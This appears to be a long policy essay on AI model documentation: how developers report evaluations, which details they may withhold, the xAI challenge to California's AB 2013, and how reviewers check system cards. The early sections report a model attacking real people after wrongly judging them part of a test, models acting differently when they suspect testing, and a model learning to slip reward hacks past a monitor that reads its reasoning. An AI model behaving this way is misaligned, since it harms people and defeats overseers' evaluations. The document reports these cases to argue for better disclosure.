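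A developer should report how often the model showed signs of recognizing that it was being tested, and how it behaved with and without those signs. For example, a model might mention being tested in 400 out of 1,000 runs, and misbehave in four of those runs and in 30 of the other 600.

| Runs | Number | Misbehaviour | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model mentions a test | 400 | 4 | 1.0% |
| Model doesn't mention a test | 600 | 30 | 5.0% |
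| All | 1,000 | 34 | 3.4% |

The headline figure would usually be 3.4%, but 5% is probably a better guide to real use. Even 5% could be too low, because a model can suspect it is being tested without writing that down. The two groups of runs may also differ in other ways, for example if the least realistic scenarios are also the least tempting. The best check is to run more and less realistic versions of the same scenario and report both results.

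Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed AISI's July test in simulation. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the evaluation, as it had in the original incident, when those people were real. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

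This is a strong argument against dismissing bad behaviour on the grounds that "the model thought it was a simulation". Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even then. A developer that leaves out such runs should at least report how many there were.

Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but more often said that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Readers can't tell which explanation is right from the attack rate alone, and a card that gave only the rate would leave out the disagreement.

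### From the result to the release

The record of a decision should list the options the company considered, the results it had at the time, the choice it made and who made it. It should also include serious disagreements. For example, OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update despite the doubts of expert testers, and users learned about those doubts only afterwards.

A test result can affect a release in several ways short of cancelling it. OpenAI's card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for biological research, reports that the model's biological and chemical capabilities met the company's "High" threshold but not its "Critical" one. A reader can look up which safeguards each level requires. Because of Opus 5.5's cybersecurity skills, Anthropic temporarily set a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it worked to reduce how many harmless requests its classifiers block. The burden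 on users is part of that decision, so the documentation should describe it.

Sometimes a result changes the company's assessment of risk but not its decision. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but still released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Readers can't tell how much more evidence would raise the estimate to "moderate", or whether that would stop a release.

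Safeguards also keep changing after a card comes out. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models respond to 542 biology prompts, some of which they should answer and some of which they should refuse. On 29 October, Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the prompts it should answer. A week later it answered 56.7%, while still refusing about 99% of the dangerous ones. Researchers who had found it too restrictive in October would have had good reason to try it again. Grok 4.7's refusals of dangerous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80% in a month. Developers should therefore date every safeguard result and add a new result when they change the safeguards.

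## Deciding what to publish, what to give regulators and what to withhold

Developers have six main reasons to keep parts of a model's documentation secret: competition, misuse, the need to keep test questions private, security, privacy and the risk of lawsuits. These reasons justify hiding different things from different people. A recipe for a cheaper training run could help a competitor but would be safe with a regulator. A prompt that gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen is risky in almost anyone's hands. Readers can't judge either reason when a developer withholds something "for competitive and safety reasons", so the developer should name the one that applies and explain how the harm would happen.

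### Testing each reason

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, makes the competitive argument at length in a court filing against a California law on training data, xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). If it revealed details about its datasets, xAI writes, "competitors would immediately move to acquire the sources they are missing". It gives the example of legal data. Most developers would think of using court websites, but one that also used the legal site Justia or the Government Publishing Office could gain an advantage, and a rival could copy it as soon as it knew. xAI makes similar arguments about the size of its datasets and its methods for cleaning them.

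Disclosure could plausibly help rivals if it covers specific sources and methods, but much less so if it covers things they already know or would guess. A good test is whether a competent rival would change its plans after reading the item. Learning only that a developer used reinforcement learning would not change a rival's plans. Details also lose competitive value as new models come out, though methods that carry over to later models keep theirs for longer. xAI, for example, released Grok-2 in August 2024, Grok-3 in February 2025 and Grok-4 in July 2025, about half a year apart.

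Misuse is different because it would harm the public, so a company shouldn't publish dangerous details just because it doesn't mind rivals seeing them. Dangerous details include working jailbreak prompts and detailed laboratory instructions, but usually not scores, thresholds or the number of hours testers spent attacking the safeguards.

Data filtering is a harder case. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the California law, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Without transparency, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has removed such data. But publishing a list of the removed papers would show attackers what to read. The developer can publish the categories it removed and the effect on the model's test scores,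 and keep the list to itself.

Private test questions need to stay secret because models can memorise leaked answers. Suppose a model gets 60% on a test of 200 questions, then 20 of the questions leak. If the next model is no better but has memorised those 20 answers, it will score about 64%. That gap can decide which of two rivals appears to lead. This justifies withholding the questions, but the developer can still publish their number, subjects and marking rules.

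Security covers the systems that protect the weights and the monitors that watch for misbehaviour. Anthropic's test with Mythos Preview showed that a model that can read its monitor's reasoning can learn to get some reward hacks past the monitor. A developer that publishes its monitor's exact instructions could also end up training its next model on them. The developer can safely publish how often the monitor catches misbehaviour, and can usually describe a security flaw after fixing it.

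A company can withhold details to protect the privacy of the people in the data, the users and the workers who grade answers. Privacy rarely justifies hiding a whole category of data, since a company can disclose that it trained on users' conversations without publishing any of them. The report should describe members of small groups in more general terms. If only three specialists took a test, for example, their degrees and employers could identify them.

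Legal exposure is the weakest reason to withhold information, because the "harm" is often that someone with a valid claim could sue. It isn't among SB 53's grounds for redaction, which AGORA reproduces. The best argument for it is that employees will record fewer doubts if anything they write can become evidence in a lawsuit, which leaves the regulator with less to read. That's a good reason to let companies report to the regulator confidentially, but it does little to justify a vague public list of data sources. Courts can already issue protective orders, which typically let the other side's lawyers inspect sensitive material without making it public. xAI itself cites one in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

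### What makes something a trade secret

Under California law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has tried to keep secret. Federal law is similar. To show that it has tried, xAI describes confidentiality agreements, access that expires when a project no longer needs it, and exercises that simulate security breaches. A new combination of public information can qualify, so a mixture of datasets could be a trade secret even if anyone can download each dataset.

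Hattingh (2026) writes in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that companies can claim protection more easily for "nuts and bolts" details than for general descriptions, because competitors can copy the details directly. A company with a new rule for selecting documents can disclose that it filters its data without revealing the rule.

Here are three ways to describe one invented filter:

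- **Purpose:** "We filtered web pages to improve the model's mathematics."
- **Outcome:** "The filter removed 70% of the pages and raised our mathematics score from 41% to 46%."
- **Recipe:** the filter's code, the examples that trained it and the cut-off score.

A regulator can learn a lot from a data filter's purpose and results without the developer publishing the method a rival would need to build the same filter. But knowing how much filtering helped can still show a rival what to work on. If the result is surprising, the developer can publish an approximate figure, such as "a gain of a few points", and give the exact scores to a reviewer.

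In trade-secret cases, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also requires a company to identify its secret precisely enough to separate it from general knowledge in the field, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains. Developers should apply the same rule internally by writing one sentence that names the secret before they withhold an item. "Our data practices" is too vague, but "the order in which we introduce four code datasets" might qualify.

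### xAI's case against AB 2013

The biggest legal dispute over these questions concerns AB 2013, California's requirement to publish a high-level summary of training data. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and published a short summary the next day.

xAI makes three claims. It argues that publication would destroy its trade secrets, which the US Constitution protects as property, without compensation. The law offers no way to mark anything as confidential, and it covers models released since January 2022, two years before legislators introduced the bill. xAI also argues that the state is violating its right to free speech by forcing it to speak. Finally, it calls the law too vague to follow, because companies can't tell whether a summary "must be 100 words or 100 pages".

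All three claims rest on the argument that only competitors would benefit from disclosure. xAI writes that ordinary customers can't judge a model from its datasets and that they care about how well it works. The company considers test reports from developers or outside certifiers "far more useful to consumers than raw data".

California replies in its court filing that the law requires "only the disclosure of factual and commercial information" (quoted in MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law*, 2026). The bill's author, Jacqui Irwin, said it would help consumers "compare competing systems and services", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. In a brief supporting the state, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) compares the summary to an ingredient label and points out that developers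 don't have to hand over their datasets, algorithms or source code.

In another supporting brief, two AI policy groups and several researchers give a better answer to xAI's point about consumers. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports their warning that undisclosed training data can conceal "benchmark contamination". If customers should rely on test scores, as xAI suggests, they need to know whether the model was trained on the test questions. A high-level summary usually won't settle that, but it can show which data sources to check.

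On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He accepted that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets" (quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026, *Trade Secrets 2026*), but xAI had described the industry in general terms and hadn't alleged that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual. Bernal also noted that xAI used "dataset" throughout its complaint with apparent ease, which weakened its argument that the word was unclear.

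The free-speech claim came closest to succeeding. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, so the state would have to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but that was not enough because xAI had to show it was likely to win.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, California argued that xAI hadn't identified a specific trade secret that it would have to publish. In its reply brief, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains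 in force. The appeal is only about whether to block the law for now, so the constitutional questions could remain open even after a ruling.

xAI's property claim looks weak. Hattingh knows of no case in which a company has won by arguing that a disclosure law seized its trade secret outright. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published general summaries. If California accepts those, argues Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, xAI will probably have to show why its own would reveal more. xAI also says that its published summary contains no trade secrets. The real disagreement is therefore about further detail that California might demand later, and the state has declined to rule out enforcement against xAI.

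xAI has a better point about how California wrote the law. AB 2013 doesn't let a developer give the sensitive part to a regulator and publish the rest. Hattingh, who is mostly sceptical of xAI's case, agrees that more controlled disclosure could serve some of the public interest. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, which Sokhansanj calls a "safety valve". Redaction wouldn't answer the free-speech claim, however, because the developer would still have to publish everything else. A broad ruling for xAI on free speech could therefore also threaten the transparency rules in SB 53, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports.

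### Five questions for each item

Whatever the courts decide, developers will still have to make most of these choices themselves. They can ask five questions about each item, in this order:

1. Who needs this, and for what decision?
2. What harm would publication do, to whom, and how?
3. Would a less precise version meet the reader's need?
4. Who could safely see the full version?
5. When will the danger have passed?

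A company should ask who needs an item before it asks what harm publishing it could do. If it starts with harm, it can nearly always imagine some, and it will withhold too much because it has no reader's need to weigh against that harm. The company can justifiably withhold an item that nobody outside needs. If someone does need it and nobody can describe a realistic harm, the company should publish it.

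Suppose a developer's pretraining data consists of 47% web pages, 22% code, 18% synthetic text, 8% licensed material and 5% books. Customers and researchers want to know roughly what the model was trained on, and especially how much of that data was written by other models. A rival could copy the exact proportions. The developer can therefore publish "about half web pages, about a fifth each of code and synthetic text, and the rest licensed material and books". It gives the exact figures to the regulator and publishes them two years later.

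### Where each item belongs

The placements in this table are the author's judgement and don't come from any law or standard. They are meant for a large commercial developer whose main product is the model. "Reviewer" means a regulator or an outside expert who has agreed to keep the material confidential. A dash means there is nothing to add.

| Item | Publish | Show only to a reviewer | Reasonable to withhold | When secrecy ends |
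|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage list | Every stage in order, with its method and starting checkpoint | Internal checkpoint records | – | – |
| Reward type | Kinds of grader and their rough shares; whether they saw visible reasoning | Exact weights | Most reward code | When the model retires |
| Grader instructions | General specification in full; summary of task guides | Task guides that the reviewer selects | Other task guides | After two years |
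| Data sources | Main sources by name; any use of customer data or other models' outputs | Full list with amounts | Personal records | After two years, except personal records |
| Data mixture | Rough shares | Exact shares for each stage | – | After two years |
| Filter for hazardous data | Categories removed and effect on scores | Rules and error rates | List of removed documents | No fixed date |
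| Hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) | Any that help explain a reported behaviour | Others on request | Routine settings | Developer's choice |
| Parameter count | A range | At least two significant figures | – | When the model retires |
| Compute | A range, and what the total includes | The figure and the calculation | – | After two years |
| Test protocol | Full record for every published score | Detailed logs | – | – |
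| Test prompts | General instructions and a few unused example questions | Private questions, under supervision | – | When the test retires |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Scores, thresholds and conclusion | Questions and transcripts, if the reviewer can store them safely | – | Yearly review |
| Successful attacks on safeguards | Number, severity, effort needed and whether a fix worked | Working prompts | – | Once they no longer work on any major model |
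| Failed tests | Failures of the release version, and any that changed the plan | Other failed safety tests | Routine debugging | – |
| Training errors | What happened, share affected, likely effect and how staff found it | Logs and size of the run | Names of staff | – |
| Release decision | Options, main evidence and what would change the decision | Internal disagreements in full | Names of junior staff | – |

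The two-year limit is a rough guess. At xAI's recent pace, a company would release about four new models in that time, and most of the old recipe would be out of date. A company still using the same method could reasonably ask for longer, as long as it explained this when the two years were up.

Companies will probably object most to the row on failed tests. Early checkpoints often fail, and a company that runs more tests will find more failures, so a rule to publish every one would penalize companies for testing carefully. The table therefore makes public only failures of the version that customers get and failures that led the company to change something. SecureBio's finding about an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra is an example of the second kind, because it led OpenAI to update the variant.

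Ordinary benchmarks need a different safeguard, because a developer can hide weak results by leaving them out. If it ran 40 benchmarks on the final model and published results for only 25, it should at least name the other 15. Otherwise readers can't tell whether it omitted them because they were redundant or because the scores were bad.

Publishing training errors gives rivals little useful information. The developer risks embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit, but neither outweighs the public's interest in knowing that something went wrong.

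Graders' marking guides for particular tasks can stay confidential, but the general specification they work from should be public. A company may pay experts for months to write guides for thousands of tasks, and a rival could save that money by copying them. The specification affects how the model treats everyone who uses it. Anthropic already publishes Claude's constitution. The reviewer should choose which task guides to read, since a developer could pick the most flattering ones.

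Companies can usually withhold hyperparameters, since customers and regulators are unlikely to need details such as the learning rate. Scientists will object because they need these settings to reproduce a training run, but few people could afford to reproduce one of the largest runs. A company should still publish a setting that explains a model's behaviour. For example, if it weakened the penalty for drifting from an earlier model and the new model became more flattering, it should publish that change.

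The data rows will leave some creators unsatisfied. An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on one of her drawings might get a source and a collection period from an AB 2013 summary, as Popular AI points out, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. Publishing a list of millions of works might help competitors, but a tool that let people look up one work at a time would reveal much less. The developer could limit the number of searches to stop competitors from reconstructing the dataset.

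### Ways to disclose part of an item

Ranges are the simplest tool, but the developer has to choose their limits carefully. Suppose a model took 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Rounded to the nearest power of ten, that is 10²⁶, and readers might think the model had reached California's threshold. "Between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶" is just as vague but shows that the model is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk and below California's.

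Developers also need to check their published numbers together. With the formula C = 6ND, anyone who knows two of the three quantities can calculate the third. If a company publishes compute of 3 × 10²⁵ operations and 20 trillion training tokens, then:

N = C / (6D) = (3 × 10²⁵) / (6 × 20 × 10¹²) = 250 billion parameters

Withholding the parameter count would then achieve very little. For a mixture-of-experts model, the result is the number of parameters each token uses, which may interest a rival even more.

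Sometimes companies can disclose a substitute measure, such as opaque serial depth instead of a full description of the architecture. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that companies could report this depth as a multiple of an open model's. Scientists would know whether to worry if a company reported "four times the depth of" a named open model, and rivals would not learn the design.

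A summary should keep the facts that could change a reader's mind. "We tested for biological risks and applied appropriate safeguards" leaves out what the company found and which safeguards it applied. "The model exceeded our threshold for helping novices, so we added filters" is almost as short and includes both. To check a summary, a company can give it to someone who has read the full document and ask which omissions would anger them.

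Delayed release suits information that loses its value over time, but without a set date or triggering event, the developer can easily end up never publishing it. When the developer releases the model, it can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the full document. Once the document comes out, anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm that nobody has changed it, though this doesn't prove that the document was accurate. The file should also include some random text, because otherwise an outsider could discover a short secret, such as a single number, by trying every likely value.

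Developers can give a regulator the full version confidentially, as they do with the EU's documentation form and SB 53's reports on internal risk. The public then has to trust the regulator to read the file and act on it. Governments can publish some of the information in aggregate. Starting in January 2027, according to AGORA, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on safety incidents that doesn't identify the companies. There are so few large developers that readers may often be able to guess which ones were involved.

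Hattingh points out that some risks become clear only after many people have looked at the information, as when scientists discover years later that a listed ingredient is toxic. A regulator with a small staff can check a file for problems it already knows about, but it will probably miss some that an outside specialist would notice.

An attestation lets the public benefit from a confidential review. An outside party sees the material and signs a public statement about what it supports. The statement should give the question, the material that the reviewer saw and didn't see, how the reviewer checked it, who paid, and whether the developer could block the result. For an invented model and reviewer, it might read:

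> We examined 300 graded attempts chosen at random from all of Model A's reinforcement learning. No grader received the model's visible reasoning in any of them. We did not see the reward code or check any earlier model. The developer paid us a fixed fee and could not change or block this statement.

Readers can use these numbers to work out how much reassurance the review gives. If graders had received the reasoning in 1% of attempts, the chance of finding no cases in a sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The review is therefore good evidence that the problem affected less than about 1% of attempts, but it can't rule out a problem that affected 0.01%. Readers couldn't work this out from a statement that the reviewer had "found no evidence of exposure".

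Reviewers can sometimes check a company's claims without seeing the secret itself. Redwood suggests that they could verify claims about a model's architecture by interviewing employees, if employees also had a way to report false claims to them. This would protect the design well, but it relies on employees being willing to contradict their employer. For experiments on whether visible reasoning can be monitored, however, Redwood asks that reviewers see the unredacted results, run their own tests and publish their findings, perhaps every six months.

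A company's summary can make an outside review sound more conclusive than it was, as Anthropic's summary of METR's work on Opus 5.5 did. Developers should link to the reviewer's full statement whenever they mention it and should not paraphrase it as approval.

Supervised access suits material that would lose its value if a copy leaked. A reviewer might read private test questions on an offline computer, or send the developer a program that searches the training data and returns only a count. The reviewer should write the program and be able to test it on known examples, such as a document that is certainly in the data. If the search misses that document, a count of zero for other documents is weak evidence that they are absent.

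If the developer still has to remove something, the gap should be visible and have a reason beside it, as SB 53 requires. For example:

> The developer removed two paragraphs on the marking guide for coding tasks because they contain a trade secret. The EU's AI Office has the full text. The developer will publish it by December 2028.

This takes three sentences and reveals nothing about the guide. It also makes overuse of the trade secret label easy to spot. If one company labels 60 passages as trade secrets and a rival labels four, journalists and regulators can ask why the numbers differ.

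### How much the open developers prove

Supporters of disclosure often point to developers that already publish nearly everything. IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the transparency index, and the Apertus and Olmo teams publish their full training recipes. These developers show that it is possible to keep records this detailed, publish them and carry on working.

Disclosure could hurt OpenAI or Anthropic more than it hurts IBM, the Apertus universities or Ai2. IBM also earns money from consulting, software and hardware, and its business customers may value openness more than having the most capable model. The Apertus universities have public funding, and Ai2 is a nonprofit. A company that depends on selling access to the best model has more to lose if a rival catches up three months sooner.

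DeepSeek is a closer comparison because it competes directly with the leading companies. It still published the rewards for each stage of R1's training, but it also lets people download its models, so secrecy may matter less to its business. Once the method was public, any competitor could use it, which is what xAI fears.

The most persuasive examples come from the leading companies. While competing with each other, OpenAI named three of the models that wrote synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic published the share of training attempts in which graders saw Mythos Preview's reasoning. If either company claims that an item is too valuable to publish, the first thing to check is whether its closest rival has already published the same thing.

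## Checking a finished description

A reviewer can find many of the faults in a system card without access to the model. Most of this work requires only the public documents, the developer's previous card and a calculator. It makes sense to start with the easiest checks, since there is little point in asking an outside laboratory to confirm a score if the card gives two different values for it.

### Six steps, in order

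The reviewer first checks completeness by marking each item on the lists of what to disclose about training, rewards and tests as present, partial or absent. People miss a lot when they do this by hand. For the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they publish about their models, Wan and colleagues' team and an AI agent each searched for six companies' disclosures. On average, the agent found information the team had missed on 13 of 100 topics per company, and the team found information the agent had missed on eight. The agent also collected passages that only looked relevant. Before marking an item absent, a reviewer should therefore search the card, the developer's website and its EU data summary both by hand and with an AI system, then read every passage that turns up.

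The next check is for internal consistency, which is mostly arithmetic. The Index paper, for example, gives Anthropic 43 points in one paragraph and 46 in another. It gives Meta 28, but Stanford's announcement gives Meta 31. The 13 companies' scores average 40.69, so they must add up to 529, which they do only if Anthropic has 46 and Meta has 31.

A reported score also has to be possible given the number of tasks and attempts. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, so a model that attempts each task once can score 60.6% (40 tasks) or 62.1% (41 tasks), but not the 60.9% that Anthropic reports for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic must have run the tasks several times, dropped some or given partial credit. If every attempt either passed or failed and Anthropic dropped no tasks, a card that listed "one attempt per task" beside this score and Fable 5.1's 55.8% would contain a mistake, because five attempts per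 task is the smallest number that fits both.

In the third step, matching claims to evidence, the reviewer writes down the narrowest statement that each piece of evidence supports. Suppose a card claims that the model's safeguards "reliably block" requests for help with chemical weapons, and the evidence is that 200 attack prompts all failed. If 1.5% of such prompts worked, all 200 would still fail about 5% of the time. The evidence therefore supports "probably fewer than 1.5% of prompts like these succeed", which could still mean nearly 15,000 successes in a million attempts. It supports even less about prompts that the testers didn't think of.

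The reviewer then compares the tested model with the released one, including their checkpoints and safeguards. A company may also serve customers a quantized model, whose weights are stored less precisely to make it cheaper to run. Quantization can change the answers slightly, or more if the weights lose too much precision. The Index asks companies whether they disclose quantization for their five main distribution channels. If a card doesn't mention it, anyone with access to the product can run a few hundred public test questions and check whether the result is close to the published score.

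The fifth step is to compare the new card with the previous one and look for dropped tests, changed thresholds and numbers replaced with words. A developer may have a good reason to drop a test, for example that every new model passes it, but should state that reason. Free Systems' *Model Cards* makes such comparisons easier. It presents the reports on 28 models from nine developers as trading cards, including nine OpenAI models and seven Anthropic models. Reviewers should still check the original reports. The site's card for GPT-6 Astra shows 99.9 on ARC-AGI-3, which is the score from the more favourable of the two setups.

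The reviewer looks for outside confirmation last because it takes the most time and often depends on the developer's cooperation. For each major claim, the reviewer notes who outside the company saw the evidence, then reads that party's own statement instead of the developer's summary.

### Twenty questions

| Step | Question | Sign of an inadequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Does the card list every training stage in order? | "Extensive post-training" |
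| | Does it state what each stage rewarded, and who or what graded? | An aim such as "helpful and safe", with no grader |
| | Does it state which graders saw the visible reasoning? | A policy, with no check that it worked |
| | Does every score have a protocol record? | A benchmark's name and a percentage |
| | Does it report train-test overlap? | "We took steps to limit contamination" |
| | Does every gap have a reason? | "Withheld for competitive and safety reasons" |
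| Consistency | Do figures agree wherever they appear? | The summary and the table differ |
| | Is each score possible for that number of tasks and attempts? | 60.9% from one attempt at 66 tasks |
| | Do compute, parameters and tokens fit together? | A total several times 6*ND*, unexplained |
| Claim and evidence | Could any result have changed the conclusion? | "We judge the risk acceptable" |
| | Is each lead larger than its margin of error? | "State of the art" by one point on 100 questions |
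| | How hard did testers try to bring out dangerous behaviour? | "Rigorous red-teaming", with no hours |
| | How often did the model suspect a test? | One misbehaviour rate for all runs |
| Tested and released model | Is the tested checkpoint the released one? | "A near-final version", with no list of later changes |
| | Do customers get the same safeguards, tools and settings? | Scores only for a version that few people can use |
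| Previous report | Did any test or figure disappear? | A missing benchmark, unexplained |
| | Did any threshold or definition change? | "Still below the threshold", after the threshold moved |
| | Does a dated change log list every correction? | New numbers with no note |
| Outside confirmation | Who outside the company saw the evidence? | "We consulted external experts" |
| | Could they publish a disagreement? | Only the developer's summary is available |

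Few current cards would pass on all twenty questions, and some questions matter more than others. A missing token count inconveniences researchers, but a safety test that was run on the wrong checkpoint, or that counted no possible result as a failure, can leave the release decision without evidence. A reviewer should list serious faults like these first and never report only a total such as "15 out of 20".

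### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Index applies the first of these steps, completeness, to the whole industry. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score each company and its flagship model on 100 yes-or-no questions, with one point for each yes. Thirty-four questions cover the data, labour, computing power and methods that went into the model, 30 cover the model and its tests, and 36 cover its use after release.

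For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the team compiled reports on six others from public information. Two people independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the other 138 by discussion. Companies had a week to make an initial response to their scores, and the exchanges that followed raised the average by almost ten points, so a company that responds can look noticeably more transparent than one that doesn't.

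The 13 companies averaged 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The published evidence does not fully answer the questions about testing.

| What companies disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts to repeat those tests | 2 |
| Results of risk tests, done before release and published with it | 4 |
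| Tests of how well their safeguards work | 3 |
| Train-test overlap, measured and adequately reported | 0 |

Twelve companies, including IBM, published scores that customers and investors use to choose between models. None of them adequately reported how much of the tests the model might have seen in training, hence the zero in the last row. Test questions get into training data so easily that this should be one of the first things a buyer asks about.

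Of the companies that stayed out, one told the researchers that it didn't consider itself an AI developer, another said its team was too busy, and a third said this kind of transparency isn't appropriate for companies that sell to businesses. The third reason is hard to accept, because the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses.

### Why the average fell

The Index's average score fell 17 points from its 2024 level of 58, mostly because the researchers scored a different set of companies, so the fall overstates how much more secretive companies became. Nine companies appear in both editions, and by the Index's published scores their average fell from about 55 to 49. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged only 21.5, and several high scorers from 2024 were missing.

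Even the six-point fall isn't a reliable measure of how companies' behaviour changed, because the questions changed too. Of the 100 questions in the 2025 edition, 55 were new, 36 were revised and nine stayed the same. Some became stricter. The old Index gave a point for any clear description of several things a model could do. The new one requires a list of the abilities that the company specifically trained for, so a company could have published the same text in both years and lost the point.

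The average also combines gains and losses. Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Meta's by 29, but Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that IBM's and Writer's rose significantly. Better evidence of a real decline is that some companies stopped publishing particular facts, as AI21 Labs did with its training compute. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the researchers contacted them also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

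No 2026 edition seems to have come out by early December. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeats the finding that transparency declined in 2025 and adds that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes a narrower review from May 2026, in which the nonprofit Partnership on AI examined more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see how well 13 developers document their models' effects after release.

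A high score on the Index doesn't mean that a company's statements are true. IBM earned a point for disclosing that it spent about $10 million on its Granite 3 8B model, because the scorers required a clear figure but not proof. A company can earn some points by stating that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it. A high score also doesn't mean that a model is safe, because a company could fully describe a dangerous model. Every question counts the same, so disclosing how much water the training used earns as many points as publishing risk tests.

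The Index is most useful as a list of gaps to ask companies about, and they sometimes disclose more when asked. Sixteen companies had promised the Biden administration that they would protect their models' weights from theft, and 11 of them had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. A year later, Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies they studied described their protections, partly because the Index had prompted some of them to disclose more.

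### Late, missing and shrinking reports

A model card published weeks after the model comes too late to help early users decide whether to adopt it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a card. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes the model card and technical report as significantly delayed, and British lawmakers asked whether Google had kept its public promises to publish such documents. In April 2025, Google told the news site TechCrunch that the model was still an "experimental" release and that the card would follow at general availability.

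| Model or developer | What was late, missing or reduced | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Model card and technical report came late | The release was "experimental" |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | No system card | OpenAI told TechCrunch that it wasn't a frontier model |
| Llama 4 (2025) | No technical report | Unclear |
| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | Technical report and checkpoints due after the model | Promised "in the coming weeks" |
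| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (2026) | "A small fraction" where an earlier document gave a percentage | "Technical errors" caused the exposure; no reason for the vaguer figure |
| Developers that the EU's AI Office questioned (2026) | No public summary of training data | Not public |

Google's explanation is weak because the public could already use the model. A company can call any release experimental, so a reviewer should measure the delay from the first day that anyone other than the company and its testers had access.

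OpenAI had a better argument. A developer that releases a slightly cheaper version of a documented model shouldn't have to write another 200 pages. But it should publish a short note with test results showing that the new model is no more capable or dangerous than the old one. Without those results, readers would still have to check the claim that the new model is "not a frontier model".

Reviewers should name the exact document that is missing. Meta published a model card for Llama 4, including an estimate of 1,999 tons of carbon emissions from training, but not an engineering report. It would be wrong to write "Meta published nothing", or to write "Meta documented the model" without saying how.

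Length is a poor guide to whether a developer is disclosing less. A developer could halve a 300-page card by removing repetition without losing any information, or add 50 pages of benchmarks while deleting the one sentence about its graders. The side-by-side comparison with the previous card would reveal that deletion. Wan and colleagues found a similar decline across the industry, with only about half of the companies disclosing their training stages and the objective of each, fewer than in earlier editions.

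### Checking that a document is true

Anyone can easily confirm that a system card exists, but checking that it is true requires access to the model, the company's records or its staff, and much of the current system does not include that check. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil society groups and several researchers and politicians object that the EU's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. These are sensible places to start, because an inspector can compare a compute figure with data-centre records and a laboratory can rerun a test.

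| Who checks | What they can confirm | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A reader of public documents | Gaps, contradictions and impossible numbers | Can't tell whether the test happened as described |
| An evaluator with access to the product | Scores and safeguards of the released model | Can't see training or unpublished tests |
| An evaluator with early or internal access | Behaviour without safeguards; selected internal evidence | Depends on what the developer chooses to show |
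| An auditor under the White House accord | Whether the company's safety controls work | Has no stated duty to check the system card |
| The EU's AI Office | Confidential documents, and the model itself | Has to ask, and publishes little of what it gets |
| The US Federal Trade Commission | Whether public claims match internal records | Can't easily judge whether a test was any good |

If a developer publishes its full protocol, an evaluator with ordinary access to the product can rerun the test and should get a result within the margin of error of the published one. A different token limit or scaffold could explain a large gap, so the gap doesn't prove dishonesty, but the developer then has to identify the difference. Without a published protocol, the developer can blame any failed replication on the settings, and nobody can prove otherwise.

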